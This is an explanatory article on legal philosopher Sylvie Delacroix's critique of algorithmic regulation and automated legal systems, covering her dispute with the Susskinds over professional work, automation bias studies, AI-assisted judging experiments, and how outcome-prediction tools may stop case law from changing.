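# Sylvie Delacroix's critique of algorithmic regulation and automated legal systems

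## What is Delacroix criticising, and in which writings?

Sylvie Delacroix is a legal philosopher who holds the Jeff Price Chair in Digital Law at King's College London and directs its Centre for Data Futures. According to Dartmouth's 2025 profile, *Sylvie Delacroix*, she studies the role of habit in ethical life, conversation as a place for moral experiment, and how large language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots) communicate uncertainty that numbers cannot capture. An older profile, Silicon Flatirons' *Sylvie Delacroix*, describes her work more broadly as covering law and ethics, and the design of computer systems for "morally-loaded contexts".

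Since 2017 Delacroix has written about what happens to law when software gives legal advice, forecasts or makes legal decisions, or steers what people do. Delacroix criticises people who judge legal software by its results alone, holding that lawyers owe their clients more than a reliable outcome and that law changes only while people keep questioning it. Delacroix does not oppose the software itself. In an interview, Thomson Reuters' *How could AI impact the justice system* (2018), Delacroix expected many areas of practice to need fewer lawyers, and complained that law schools were failing to train the ones who would be needed, especially in data governance.

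### Algorithmic regulation

Algorithmic regulation means steering conduct or managing risk through computer systems that continually collect data from the people or things they regulate, compute from it and act on the result. The legal scholar Karen Yeung set out the concept in the article *Algorithmic regulation* (2018), which first appeared online in 2017. Each system has a goal set beforehand, and it uses the data either to adjust its own operations or to prompt someone else to adjust them.

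Yeung takes this three-part structure from cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. The usual example is a thermostat, which has a target temperature, a thermometer, and a switch that turns the boiler on. Regulation by human officials has the same parts, which Martin Lodge and Andrea Mennicken call "directors", "detectors" and "effectors" in their contribution to Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues' *Algorithmic Regulation* (2017). These set standards, gather information and modify behaviour respectively. At each stage Yeung distinguishes two options. The right-hand column below applies them to an invented benefits office that wants to catch fraud.

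| Stage | Options | In a benefits office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the standard | Fixed or adaptive | An earnings limit written into the regulations, or a threshold for suspicion that moves as new cases come in |
| Gathering information | Historic data or predictions from inferred data | A mismatch between last month's claim and a payroll record, or a score for how likely a claimant is to cheat |
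| Changing behaviour | Recommendation or automatic execution | A note to a caseworker, or software that stops the payment |

Two options at each of three stages give eight forms of algorithmic regulation, which affect people very differently. Suppose a claimant works irregular hours. In the mildest form, the software compares the claim with the employer's payroll report, finds that the claimant earned too much in March, and notifies a caseworker. The caseworker telephones and learns that the March pay included arrears from January. With the other option at all three stages, the software identifies suspicious claims using a statistical pattern that it keeps re-estimating. It raises the claimant's score because irregular pay and a recent change of address resemble earlier frauds, and it stops the payment before any official has looked at the file. The claimant then has no published limit to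 point to, no wrong entry to correct, and no official who made the decision and could reconsider it.

Real systems tend to fall between these two. *Keep the change*, a commentary on Delacroix's work from the computational law research project COHUBICOL, describes System Risk Indication (SyRI), which the Dutch social affairs ministry adopted in 2014. SyRI analysed data on people in chosen areas and issued "risk notifications" about those who seemed likely to break social security rules. In Yeung's terms, this is prediction at the middle stage and closer to recommendation at the last, since a notification is not yet a penalty. A Dutch court later declared the system unlawful.

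The scope of algorithmic regulation depends on the definition used. Yeung's original definition requires continuous, real-time data collection, so it might exclude a fraud check that runs on stored files once a quarter. In *Algorithmic regulation*, Ulbricht and Yeung (2021) define the concept more loosely as sustained, intentional attempts to influence behaviour or manage risk by algorithmic decision-making. They mention fraud detection among the settings where people use algorithms, alongside police work, social work, stock trading and the assessment of employees. They still require a regulatory purpose. If an algorithm changes how people behave but nobody designed or deployed it to regulate anything, they treat the result as some other kind of social ordering.

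Ulbricht and Yeung also report that public services adopted these tools faster during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments used apps to trace contacts and control movement. Lawyers have continued to use the term since. Smuha applies it to public authorities in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law* (2024) and asks how their reliance on such systems can damage the principles of the rule of law in the European Union.

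### Regulating people, forecasting judgments and doing lawyers' work

Delacroix's critique extends well beyond algorithmic regulation in Yeung's sense. It covers three uses of software, and an argument that works against one may be weak against another.

Software that regulates people acts on them whether or not they asked for it. Examples include benefit-fraud detection and several police tools that the Law Society of England and Wales, the solicitors' professional body, cited when it launched a commission on algorithms in the justice system. Two of these tools, described in Legal Futures' *Ethical risks of using algorithms in justice system under spotlight*, were Durham Constabulary's algorithm for assessing a person's risk of reoffending and Kent Police's algorithm for mapping where crime was likely.

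Software that predicts legal decisions has a different audience, mostly litigants, their lawyers, and businesses whose risk models depend on how cases are decided. Delacroix (2018), in *Computer Systems Fit for the Legal Profession?*, reviews the systems then attracting attention. One classified cases before the European Court of Human Rights by whether the state had violated a given article of the European Convention on Human Rights, and was right 79 percent of the time. Its input was text from cases the court had already published, so its task differed somewhat from that of a lawyer before a hearing. Another, by Daniel Katz and colleagues, covered nearly two centuries of US Supreme Court cases and predicted with 70.2 percent accuracy whether the court would reverse the decision under review. The same researchers later reached 80.8 percent by pooling the guesses of a crowd of people.

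A forecast leaves the decision with the judge, but Delacroix told Legal Futures that prediction could be a "double-edged weapon", because people may not bring cases that an algorithm predicts they will lose. If a court adopted the forecast as its ruling, the model would be making law for the parties. Delacroix treats that as a further step that some enthusiasts would welcome.

Other software does lawyers' work for a client or an employer. Leighton Andrews, in the collection with Lodge and Mennicken, reports that the UK's Serious Fraud Office had used software to review 30 million documents at up to 600,000 a day, when a team of barristers would have managed 3,000 a day. Delacroix adds the examples of tools that detect unfair clauses in online consumer contracts and tools for contesting parking fines.

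The important distinction here is between wholesale automation, which replaces the human professional entirely for a given task, and decision-support systems, which inform or prompt a human who still makes the decision. Delacroix sees little harm in wholesale automation for parking fines and much administrative work, provided that it preserves transparency, accountability and privacy as far as possible. When a client is vulnerable in ways beyond not knowing the law, her presumption is in favour of decision support. The distinction is close to Yeung's between automatic execution and recommendation. It can blur in practice, since a recommendation that an overworked official always follows has much the same effect as an automatic decision.

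A single tool can also move from one use to another. A reoffending score influences how the police decide to deal with a suspect. When the score is presented to a judge, it influences a legal decision, and the defence lawyer may have their own software to respond to it.

### Explicit rules and recorded data

Older legal software consisted mainly of expert systems, which apply explicit rules that people have written down. An expert system for benefits might contain a rule to refuse a claim if the claimant's savings exceed the limit. Such systems work only if someone can state the rules. Economists used to apply the same test to decide which jobs could be automated. "Routine" tasks followed rules that a programmer could specify. Other tasks, of which medical diagnosis was a standard example, seemed safe from automation because skilled people often cannot explain what they do. As the philosopher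 Michael Polanyi put it, "we can know more than we can tell".

Delacroix argues that machine learning made the test obsolete because it learns from recorded data and needs no explicit rules. In the simplest case, the data are pairs (x, y), where x is the input and y the correct label. The learning process searches for a function f: X → Y that fits the pairs and can then label new inputs. Delacroix's example is a system for diagnosing skin cancer, where x is the pixels of a photograph and y is whether the lesion is cancerous. It performed on a par with 21 board-certified dermatologists. The European human rights system worked the same way, with text instead of pixels. For the benefits office, x would be everything on file about a claim and y would be whether investigators had found fraud.

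This procedure does not require f to resemble the way a dermatologist or an investigator thinks. Delacroix therefore objects to the economist David Autor's description of machine learning as an attempt to infer the tacit rules behind skilled work. She goes further and says that f does not in fact reflect those rules. The method alone does not support that stronger claim, because a particular system may still have ended up with something like the dermatologist's criteria, and someone would have to examine it to find out.

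The difference still matters in court, because a judge who wants to know why a claimant lost the benefit can read the rule in an expert system. Delacroix thought in 2018 that a judge who examined a machine-learning system would find at best a large collection of seemingly random correlations. The quality of the record also matters as much as its size. If investigators spent ten years visiting one district, the labels will show fraud there and hardly any elsewhere, wherever fraud actually occurred. Lodge and Mennicken argue more generally that no algorithm is unbiased, since its initial settings and the information available for updating it both matter.

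Some systems produce their own data by acting and observing what follows. They search for a policy, a rule for choosing the next action, that keeps a long-term penalty score low. Programs that combined this method with records of human games had recently beaten expert players of the board game Go. A benefits agency that worked this way would try different letters, checks and sanctions on claimants and keep whatever reduced overpayments. This would be a strong form of Yeung's adaptive option, whereas an expert system suits a fixed standard. Algorithmic regulation can use either technology, but Delacroix worries mostly about systems that learn.

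### The texts

The writings range from a general question in legal philosophy to the design of particular systems. The University of Birmingham's *Recent publications* lists most of the dates and places of publication for those up to 2022.

- Delacroix's *Law and Habits* (2017), in the *Oxford Journal of Legal Studies*, is about the repeated behaviour that underlies legal practices. It takes up a warning by H. L. A. Hart, the English legal philosopher, that a developed legal system can go with a "sheeplike" society.
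- A talk to solicitors the same year, which the Law Society's *Ask an AI* summarises, already has the choice between augmenting professionals and replacing them. Delacroix argued that AI could strengthen professional responsibility if lawyers took part in decisions about policy and design.
- Delacroix (2018), in *From Agency-Enhancement Intentions to Profile-Based Optimisation Tools*, a four-page essay, considers what people lose when they leave decisions about what ought to be done to algorithms built on personal profiles.
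- "Computer Systems Fit for the Legal Profession?" appeared online in the journal *Legal Ethics* in December 2018. It answers Richard and Daniel Susskind's book *The Future of the Professions*, which welcomes automation as a way to make expertise cheaper and easier to get.
- "Automated Systems and the Need for Change" (2020) is a chapter in *Is Law Computable?*, edited by Simon Deakin and Christopher Markou. Its subject is what adaptive systems do to people's own capacity to bring about social and moral change.
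- "Diachronic Interpretability and Machine Learning Systems" (2022), in the *Journal of Cross-disciplinary Research in Computational Law*, adds time to the debate on explainable software: a system that people can interpret today may not remain so after years of social change.
- "Professional Responsibility: Conceptual Rescue and Plea for Reform" (2022) returns to the professions, again in the *Oxford Journal of Legal Studies*.
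- Delacroix, in *Habitual Ethics?*, an open-access book of 2022, joins the work on habit to the work on software. It compares the moral risk in legal systems with the moral risk in algorithmic ones.

Delacroix also wrote a paper called "Beware of Algorithmic Regulation".

From 2024 the papers turn to language models and the data behind them. The encyclopedia article *Sylvie Delacroix* lists "Sustainable Data Rivers?" (2024), in *Critical AI*, and "Designing with Uncertainty" (2025), in *Minds and Machines*. The 2025 paper is about language model interfaces, and its subtitle describes these interfaces as "transitional spaces for democratic revival".

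## Why is a reliable result not enough from a lawyer?

Delacroix answers this question most fully in the 2018 essay "Computer Systems Fit for the Legal Profession?". The essay is a reply to *The Future of the Professions* (2015), by Richard Susskind, a lawyer who was then technology adviser to the Lord Chief Justice of England and Wales, and Daniel Susskind, an Oxford economist.

### The Susskinds' argument

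Susskind and Susskind (2018) argue in *The Future of the Professions*, a lecture that condenses their book, that societies have professions because no one can know everything. People with legal, medical or financial problems they cannot solve alone turn to someone with "practical expertise", meaning knowledge, experience and know-how. Under a "grand bargain", society gave lawyers and doctors the exclusive right to provide certain services, and in return they were to look after a body of expertise on everyone's behalf. The Susskinds think this bargain now works badly, because most people cannot afford a good professional and outsiders often cannot tell what they are paying for.

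If the professions exist to solve a knowledge problem, anything that solves it better is a fair replacement. Richard Susskind had already helped build such a replacement in 1988, when he and Phillip Capper, the leading authority on the UK's Latent Damage Act, turned Capper's knowledge into an expert system. Users could learn from it whether it was too late to sue, without consulting Capper. Lawyers often object that a machine cannot exercise judgment. The Susskinds reply that clients want judgment because they are uncertain, so the useful question is whether a machine can handle uncertainty better than a person can. They say it can in many cases.

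Clients may also want an adviser they can trust to put their interests first, and professionals have always claimed to do so. The Susskinds reply, in a passage that Delacroix quotes at length, that "our primary need is only for a reliable outcome". They do not want dishonest advisers, but they think it too onerous to require altruistic ones. In their preface to the paperback, summarised in Legal Futures' *Clients are drawn to the advice more than the adviser, says Susskind*, they respond to audiences who insisted that people will always want a warm human being. They predict a future job for "empathisers", but report that many clients want a solution, and expect a good online service with a trusted brand to reassure most of them. Susskind (2018), in *AI, work and ‘outcome-thinking’*, recalls telling two thousand neurosurgeons that patients want health, and that neurosurgeons are merely the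 best means of providing it today.

Flood (2018), in *Are professions merely set of outcomes*, agrees with the Susskinds that professionals think too much about themselves, but objects that work also carries values and social meaning. *Automating the Professions*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, criticizes the Susskinds for reducing the values of human dispute resolution to speed and efficiency. Delacroix is more specific than either about which value is at stake and for whom.

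### What a client can lose

Delacroix accepts most of the Susskinds' criticisms of the professions and agrees that computers could make legal services cheaper and better. But she disagrees that clients' ignorance is the only reason professionals are needed. Someone who hires a mountain guide also depends on the guide's knowledge, and may die if the guide is incompetent. Yet mountain guides, like carpenters and hairdressers, are not counted among the professions. If lawyers only supply expertise, nothing separates them from other experts. The Susskinds could accept that conclusion, so Delacroix has to show what distinguishes lawyers.

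Delacroix answers with the idea of lay-professional vulnerability. People who need a lawyer or doctor know less than the expert, but they also risk losing their say in who they are. On her account, our sense of self develops as events and other people define us from outside and we accept, resist or reinterpret what they make of us. Some events nearly stop this exchange. A person on trial for murder struggles to be anything but "the murderer". Someone going through a divorce may no longer know how to continue "given who one was", a phrase Delacroix takes from the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni.

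A lawyer's conduct matters a great deal even when it doesn't change the result. Suppose two divorcing clients receive identical settlements. One lawyer asked what the client wanted life to look like afterwards and worked from the answer. The other filled in the forms and showed the client where to sign. Anyone measuring outcomes would score the two lawyers equally, but only the first client helped decide what happened. That difference can affect who the client is able to be afterwards, which a mountain guide's bad manners rarely do to a climber.

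Delacroix connects this to moral equality, the equal moral worth of persons whatever their traits or status. She draws on Sangiovanni's *Humanity without Dignity*, which examines slavery, rape and torture as forms of social cruelty. These stop victims from actively shaping and presenting a self, and so treat them as inferiors. Delacroix says that a professional who exploits a client's vulnerability with the same effect commits a wrong that differs from these only in degree. Readers can accept the more modest point that treating a frightened adult as a child, or as a file, denies that person equal standing, even if they object, as many will, to putting a condescending solicitor on the same scale as a torturer.

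The Susskinds come close to this concern when they accuse the professions of "disempowering" people by discouraging self-help. Delacroix objects that they treat the harm as psychological, when she thinks it is moral.

Delacroix (2021) narrows the claim in a later article in *Professional Responsibility*. She distinguishes the vulnerability that comes from not knowing or from having a body from what she now calls "sense of self" vulnerability, which depends on the client's situation. Her central cases include criminal and family lawyers, psychiatrists, teachers and Citizens Advice advisers. She excludes lawyers who help someone buy a company, who in her view owe the client no more than a scuba instructor owes a diver. More information will not solve the problem, she argues, because a form that discloses every risk can leave clients feeling that no one wants to hear from them. She proposes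 that courts extend the "duty to consult", which judges developed for decisions about resuscitating patients, to lawyers and teachers whose clients or pupils are vulnerable in this way.

The narrowing matters because the 2018 essay states its conclusion for the whole legal profession. The Susskinds' examples include COIN, a J. P. Morgan program that scans commercial loan agreements in seconds. The same work reportedly took lawyers about 360,000 hours. No one's sense of self depends on a loan agreement between companies, so the 2021 account gives no reason to keep lawyers on that task.

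### Access against moral character

The Susskinds anticipated a related objection. The philosopher Michael Sandel argues that markets corrupt some goods, such as human organs, and the same might be true of professional work. The Susskinds doubt that this work has a special moral character, but they say that even if it does, losing some of that character is "a price worth paying", because the work is so important and so few people can get it.

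Delacroix replies that the Susskinds describe only what society gains from the exchange, which is more equal access to expertise. They never explain what the moral character of professional work consists in. If it consists in respect for moral equality, they are proposing to give up one kind of equality for another. Delacroix cites the philosopher Bernard Williams, who observed that equal respect and equal opportunity often conflict and warned against dropping either to make life simpler.

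She then argues that no one has to choose, because the trade-off exists only if computers degrade professional work. In her view, designers can prevent this by building systems that free lawyers for the part of the job that vulnerable clients need. This is the most doubtful step in her reply. Better design may protect the lawyer's moral character, but a lawyer's time still costs money, so a system that keeps the lawyer will usually reach fewer people than one that doesn't.

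### Where the line falls

Delacroix bases her presumption in favour of decision support on the client's vulnerability. In her view, better and cheaper results do not usually make wholesale automation legitimate. Parking fines are an exception because a motorist who contests one risks losing some money and little else.

The severance-pay app she discusses is a harder case. The legislation is complicated, so an app that tells dismissed workers what their employer owes them does real good. But losing a job can also damage a person's standing and confidence, and some users will need an employment lawyer or psychological support. Delacroix thinks an app that only calculates the sum fails these users. She wants it to work as a "triage device" that refers people to suitable human advice. Apps that find unfair clauses in online contracts also help for now, but she worries that they may delay a more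 basic reform of how companies obtain consent.

The Susskinds also ask whether there are tasks that machines ought not to perform even if they can, such as passing life sentences or deciding to switch off life support. Anyone who objects to an accurate machine passing a life sentence must think that people need something besides a reliable outcome. The Susskinds call for public debate about where to set the limit, whereas Delacroix offers a principle for setting it.

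Her principle depends on the claim that algorithms cannot address the vulnerability of someone who has lost a job, however much empathy they display, but she gives little argument for it. One could object that the danger she describes comes from people. A client who consults software has no lawyer to patronise them, and might tell a program things they would be ashamed to tell a solicitor. Delacroix could answer that the client's trouble lies in how other people now see them, so being heard by another person is part of the remedy. That seems plausible for someone facing a murder charge, but it is less clear for a worker who only wants the severance money.

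Delacroix thinks most ethical lapses begin when a professional fails to notice something, such as the vulnerability of a client's relative. Routine makes this worse. She quotes G. K. Chesterton's remark that legal officials end up seeing only "the usual man in the usual place". Researchers have already built programs that help mathematicians and musicians think more creatively, and Delacroix wants similar programs to widen a lawyer's view of a case.

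### Automation bias

Keeping a lawyer in charge achieves little if the lawyer does whatever the software recommends. Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output override or replace one's better judgment. Delacroix's main evidence is an experiment that the psychologist Linda Skitka published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Skitka describes the procedure in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

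Eighty students flew simulated flights, in which they kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. Half had a computerised aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the other instruments never did. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

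| Result | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed, of the six events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, even though the students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82 percent when it was 94 percent. Professional pilots did no better in a related simulation. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), almost all of them shut down an engine after a false fire alert, then said in a questionnaire that such an alert was not enough to diagnose a fire.

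Delacroix reports that the students without the aid did better when the aid was wrong. She does not mention that students with the aid did better overall, gaining about 11 correct responses on the events where it was right and losing about six where it was wrong. A person who cares only about reliable outcomes would install the aid. The experiment supports Delacroix's worry about inattentive professionals, but it also gives some support to the Susskinds.

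The three psychologists suggested several causes. People take mental shortcuts, put less effort into shared tasks, feel less responsible for them, and obey authorities, which may include computers. Delacroix thinks the loss of responsibility and the deference to authority are especially dangerous in law. A pilot's instruments determine which facts matter and what the options are, but a lawyer often has to decide what a case is about, such as whether a divorcing client should fight for the house or for a tolerable relationship with the other parent. Such decisions are uncomfortable, and a confident recommendation gives the lawyer a chance to "pass the moral buck". It can also dispel a vague sense that something is wrong before the lawyer has put it into words. A flight simulator cannot test this idea because every event in it has a right answer.

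### Lawyers and judges with AI

Recent experiments come closer to legal work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles on debt cases in which a creditor asks to win because the debtor has not responded. They gave 66 law students case files to check against seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor had sued in time. Some randomly chosen students also saw a language model's recommendations, with supporting quotations from the file. These students were 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster, and they made 62 percent fewer errors on one requirement, proof of the balance owed. They sometimes accepted wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the model's mistakes.

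This is a good result for decision support, but on six of the seven requirements, the students with the assistant were only one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone, and on the seventh they were two points less accurate. If only accuracy mattered, the court would lose little by leaving the humans out.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger experiment in Pakistan, which randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. At the median level of exposure to judges trained to use JudgeGPT, a district resolved 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3 percent. Appeals fell slightly.

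The chat logs from this experiment are the closest thing to a measurement of how often judges pass moral responsibility to a tool. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that about a fifth of the judges' prompts involved "substantial AI delegation", such as asking what the best decision was or having the tool produce the legal reasoning with little input from the judge. The specific training reduced this, which suggests that the habit can change. John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology at La Trobe University, said that the courts had become faster but that it was unclear whether the quality of justice had improved.

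Experiments on law students' writing show both benefit and harm from AI. *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial of an AI legal research tool and OpenAI's o1-preview model, found better work with AI on four of six tasks, as Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025) reports. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz then tested how AI affects students' own reasoning, in a study of about 100 students described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Students who used AI to draw together legal materials did that task 50 to 70 percent better, and they also did better on a later analysis without AI. When all the students used AI to revise a memo, weak drafts often improved but strong ones sometimes got worse. The students whose strong drafts got worse had let AI replace their own better judgment, which is almost by definition automation bias.

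Practising lawyers make the same mistake with more at stake. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) recounts how courts have punished lawyers since late 2022 for citing authorities that do not exist. In October 2026 a federal court dealt with filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. Even the best model in *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of long legal research tasks, gave a fully acceptable answer only 42.9 percent of the time. But Delacroix's case does not depend on such failures, because she wrote for a time when machines might seem more reliable than lawyers at most of the work.

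### Lawyers who fall short

Delacroix compares software with what lawyers ought to be, and many lawyers are nothing like that. She acknowledges that there is little evidence of growing ethical awareness in the professions. Moorhead (2024), in *The Hamlyn Lectures*, describes self-regarding, unaccountable lawyers whose thinking has been shaped by money, secrecy and "moral sophistry". Delacroix treats this record as a reason for reform. She says her conclusions resemble the Susskinds', except that she adds ethical integrity to their tests of price, quality and accountability.

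The record also weakens her presumption. She holds that a professional can either relieve a client's vulnerability or make it worse. Removing the professional removes both possibilities, so her case for keeping professionals depends on their relieving vulnerability more often than they worsen it. The experiments above can't show whether they do, because they measured accuracy, speed, writing quality and appeals. Finding out would require asking clients whether they felt they had any say.

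The Susskinds draw on the sociologist Terence Johnson, who argued that talk of public service helped professionals protect a lucrative monopoly. Delacroix proposes instead that the professions answered a need for unusually strict ethical standards in certain occupations, but admits that she cannot supply the historical research in the essay. The missing history only partly weakens her argument, because a person on trial today depends on how their lawyer treats them, whatever the founders of the professions wanted. She has shown that such a client needs a careful human adviser, but without the history she has not shown that the adviser must belong to a profession with its own monopoly.

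### People with no lawyer

For many people, the alternative to software is no help. Worledge and colleagues report that about three-quarters of the 15 million civil cases Americans file in state courts each year involve someone who cannot afford a lawyer. In the Los Angeles debt cases, only 6 percent of defendants respond, and court attorneys have about four minutes to check each file. When the researchers audited 188 judgments that creditors had won this way, they found that 4 percent should never have been granted and another 10 percent were for too much money. Sudden poverty is one of Delacroix's examples of an event that threatens a person's sense of self, and these defendants may face it without speaking to anyone.

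Delacroix calls apps like the severance calculator invaluable for people who would otherwise not know their rights, and asks only that the apps refer users on for human help. But a referral helps only if someone is available to take it. The experiments suggest how much more work the available people could do with decision support. A reviewer who takes 25.9 percent less time per file can check about a third more files in the same time. JudgeGPT's 6.3 percent gain is real, but Pakistan's courts have a backlog of 2.26 million cases. The trade-off that Delacroix rejects therefore remains in a milder form, as a choice about who gets human help and how long they wait for it.

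Citizens Advice advisers, who are on her list of central cases, need not be qualified lawyers, so relying on them could shorten the wait. The Susskinds describe a "para-professional" model in which less expert people use good software to do work that once required a specialist. An adviser working this way could leave the severance legislation to the software and spend the appointment finding out what the dismissed worker wants to do next.

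## Could automated systems stop the law from changing?

Software can estimate a dismissed worker's odds of winning a lawsuit, which can spare the worker the expense and months of worry of a hopeless claim. Delacroix is concerned about what happens to the law when nobody with a weak claim sues. On her account, courts change their minds partly because people keep bringing claims that fail.

Delacroix's separate worry is that if software settles moral questions for people, they may lose the ability to ask such questions, and the values behind the law would then stop changing. Citizens could stop thinking about the law even while the courts stayed busy, just as forecasts could keep cases out of court in a country whose citizens still argue.

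### Claims that nobody brings

Case law changes when judges depart from earlier decisions. Delacroix argues that this often takes a series of unsuccessful cases, which prompt growing dissent among judges and outside the courts. If a tool predicts that such claims have a low chance of success, most claimants will give up, and the series will never start. She calls this the "inherent conservatism" of predicting outcomes.

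Suppose a country protects employees against unfair dismissal, and its courts have rejected all thirty claims from people who work with their own equipment. A courier who owns a van sues anyway and loses, as do eleven more couriers over the next six years. The fourth judge records that the company fined drivers for refusing shifts. The seventh calls the result harsh but follows precedent. In the ninth case, one of three appeal judges dissents, and a newspaper takes up the dissent. The thirteenth courier reaches the supreme court, which adopts the dissenting judge's reasoning and holds that couriers are employees.

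In a second version of this example, the first courier has a forecasting tool, trained on the thirty earlier decisions, that puts the chance of winning at 3 percent. The courier doesn't sue, and neither do the others. As a result, no judgment describes the fines, no judge dissents, and the supreme court never hears the question. Next year's forecast is still 3 percent, because the tool gets no data from claims that nobody brings.

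The tool's forecast was correct, since the first twelve couriers would have lost. Greater accuracy would therefore not help, and it might make people more willing to rely on the forecast.

The systems that Delacroix reviewed in 2018 could not have predicted that the couriers' defeats would matter. The European and US models described earlier each sorted cases under two labels. A third system, for France's Court of Cassation, sorted them into six or eight kinds of ruling, and did about six percentage points worse with eight. None of these labels records whether a lost case helped someone else to win later. Delacroix thinks developers might be able to predict that too, but sees little commercial incentive for them to try. Her view of the incentive is plausible, because a client who pays for a forecast gains nothing from a change in the law that comes after their own defeat.

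The number of claims that would disappear depends on why people bring them. A claimant who cares only about money should sue if the chance of winning multiplied by the value of a win is greater than the cost of suing. If a tool forecasts a 3 percent chance of winning £20,000, the claim is worth £600, so a courier who would have to spend £2,000 should not sue. Without the forecast, the same courier might have guessed that the chance was one in four, valued the claim at £5,000 and sued. Forecasts stop claimants like this one, who overrate their chances, but not necessarily a trade union that expects to lose and wants the law changed. The damage should therefore be greatest where no union or campaign group will pay for a case it expects to lose.

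Lawyers already tell clients that they will lose, but because lawyers disagree, a courier who hears this from one solicitor can try another. If every solicitor consults the same tool, the courier will get the same answer from each of them.

Cheap software can also encourage new claims by lowering C. If a program drafts the claim and cuts the cost to £300, the courier should sue even at 3 percent, and courts might receive more claims that are unlikely to succeed. But where the loser pays the winner's lawyers, much of the cost remains even with drafting software. A failed claim also contributes little unless a judge has time to write reasons that later cases can use, and the Los Angeles attorneys, with four minutes per file, don't have that time. Delacroix identifies a real pressure against new claims, but her argument can't establish whether it is stronger than the incentive cheaper litigation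 creates.

### A law without uncertainty

Delacroix noticed in 2018 that people who admire accurate forecasts often assume that a legal system works better the less uncertainty it leaves. Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie turned this idea into a programme in their book *The Legal Singularity* (2023). *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026) describes their goal as "functional completeness", a state in which almost any legal question has an immediate and just answer. Aidid and Alarie think uncertainty causes injustice because powerful parties exploit it and ordinary people can't afford the advice they need to deal with it. To show that the goal is feasible, they report models with more than 90 percent accuracy on the economic substance doctrine, a rule in US federal tax law about transactions whose only real purpose is to save tax.

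Markou is a critic and not a neutral source, since the book attacks his earlier work with Simon Deakin. But he reports an objection that also applies to Delacroix. Deakin and Markou had described legal reasoning as a kind of experiment, and Aidid and Alarie object that the experiment is on litigants' "life, liberty or property". In the courier example, twelve people lose their money so that the thirteenth can win, and a forecast would have spared them. Delacroix needs an answer to this, and keeping claimants ignorant of their odds would be a poor one. A public fund for cases that raise a new point would be fairer to the people who lose.

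Markou accepts that courts are slow, expensive and unequal, but denies that prediction is the solution. In his view, it moves discretion to the people who choose the training data and thresholds, whom the public can't easily question. He also thinks the accuracy figures cover only one part of legal reasoning, the correction of past errors through appeals and repeated litigation. Lawyers and judges also stretch existing legal language to cover new situations, and sometimes break with a precedent while applying it. Markou cites Binns's observation that a new precedent can overrule old ones, whereas a new data point is only added to the rest.

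Suppose the courier's 3 percent forecast came from the formula (w + 1) / (n + 2), where n is the number of past claims and w is the number that succeeded. Thirty claims without a success give 1/32. After twelve more defeats and the supreme court victory, the formula gives 2/45, or about 4 percent, but a lawyer who had read the judgment would tell the fourteenth courier to expect to win.

Simple Bayesian learning, which updates probabilities as evidence arrives, has this weakness in general. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, notes that a model's uncertainty shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, however surprising the latest item, and that researchers have designed methods to preserve some uncertainty. Programmers could also give more weight to higher courts, and a language model could take the new judgment as input. These repairs would help the fourteenth courier but not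 the first, because no system can learn from a judgment that a court has not yet made.

*Code-Driven Law* (Hildebrandt, 2020) examines legal rules written as computer code, rather than prediction. The rules may belong to a contract, a statute or an official policy. Ordinarily, parliament enacts a text, officials apply it, and courts have the final say on what it means. Code combines these steps, because the programmer must decide in advance how the rule will apply. A statute can protect "employees" and leave lawyers to argue over whether a courier is one, but a program needs a condition, such as whether the worker owns the vehicle. Hildebrandt argues that programmers must either foresee every situation or let people appeal on grounds such as unreasonableness, which reintroduces the ambiguity.

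The two scholars describe different failures. In Delacroix's, the statute is still open to argument, but forecasts keep people from coming to court to argue. When the law is written as code, the courier may come to court and find no ambiguous word to argue about. Hildebrandt had earlier asked, in *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law* (2018), whether legal prediction should count as law or as regulation. The courier's 3 percent forecast fits neither category well. It keeps a claim out of court, although no parliament enacted it, no court can overturn it, and nobody deployed it to regulate couriers.

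Both arguments are weaker because legislatures can also change the law. Parliament could extend dismissal protection to couriers without waiting for a lawsuit, and an amended program could apply the new rule everywhere immediately. Delacroix's point about losing cases concerns only the changes that judges make, so it matters less in a country that relies mainly on statutes. But legislators have to hear about a problem first, and a lost case leaves public findings, such as the fines for refusing shifts, that a campaigner can show to a minister. Legislators also need citizens to press them to act, and Delacroix doubts that such citizens will always be there.

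### Hart's sheep

Delacroix fears that people could lose their normative agency, which is the ability to question, reinterpret and help change the norms they live under. This fear began with law and only later extended to software. In *Habitual Ethics?*, Delacroix builds on H. L. A. Hart's account of how legal systems arise. A small community can live by customs that most of its members accept, but it has no settled way to identify its rules, change them or resolve disputes about them. A legal system adds officials and rules about rules to do these things, so ordinary people need only obey. Hart thought this brought immense gains in adaptability, certainty and efficiency, but it also meant that officials could run the system without most people's support and use it to oppress them. He wrote that such a society might be "deplorably sheeplike", and that the sheep might end in the slaughterhouse.

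Sean Coyle, who reviewed "Law and Habits" for Jotwell, says that Delacroix agrees with Hart that a society where only officials accept the law's rules might be "sheeplike", but rejects, or at least finds unhelpful, the premise that a legal system can rest on their acceptance alone. In the book she argues that law draws its norms from what people do together, and that a system out of touch with those practices will struggle to evolve.

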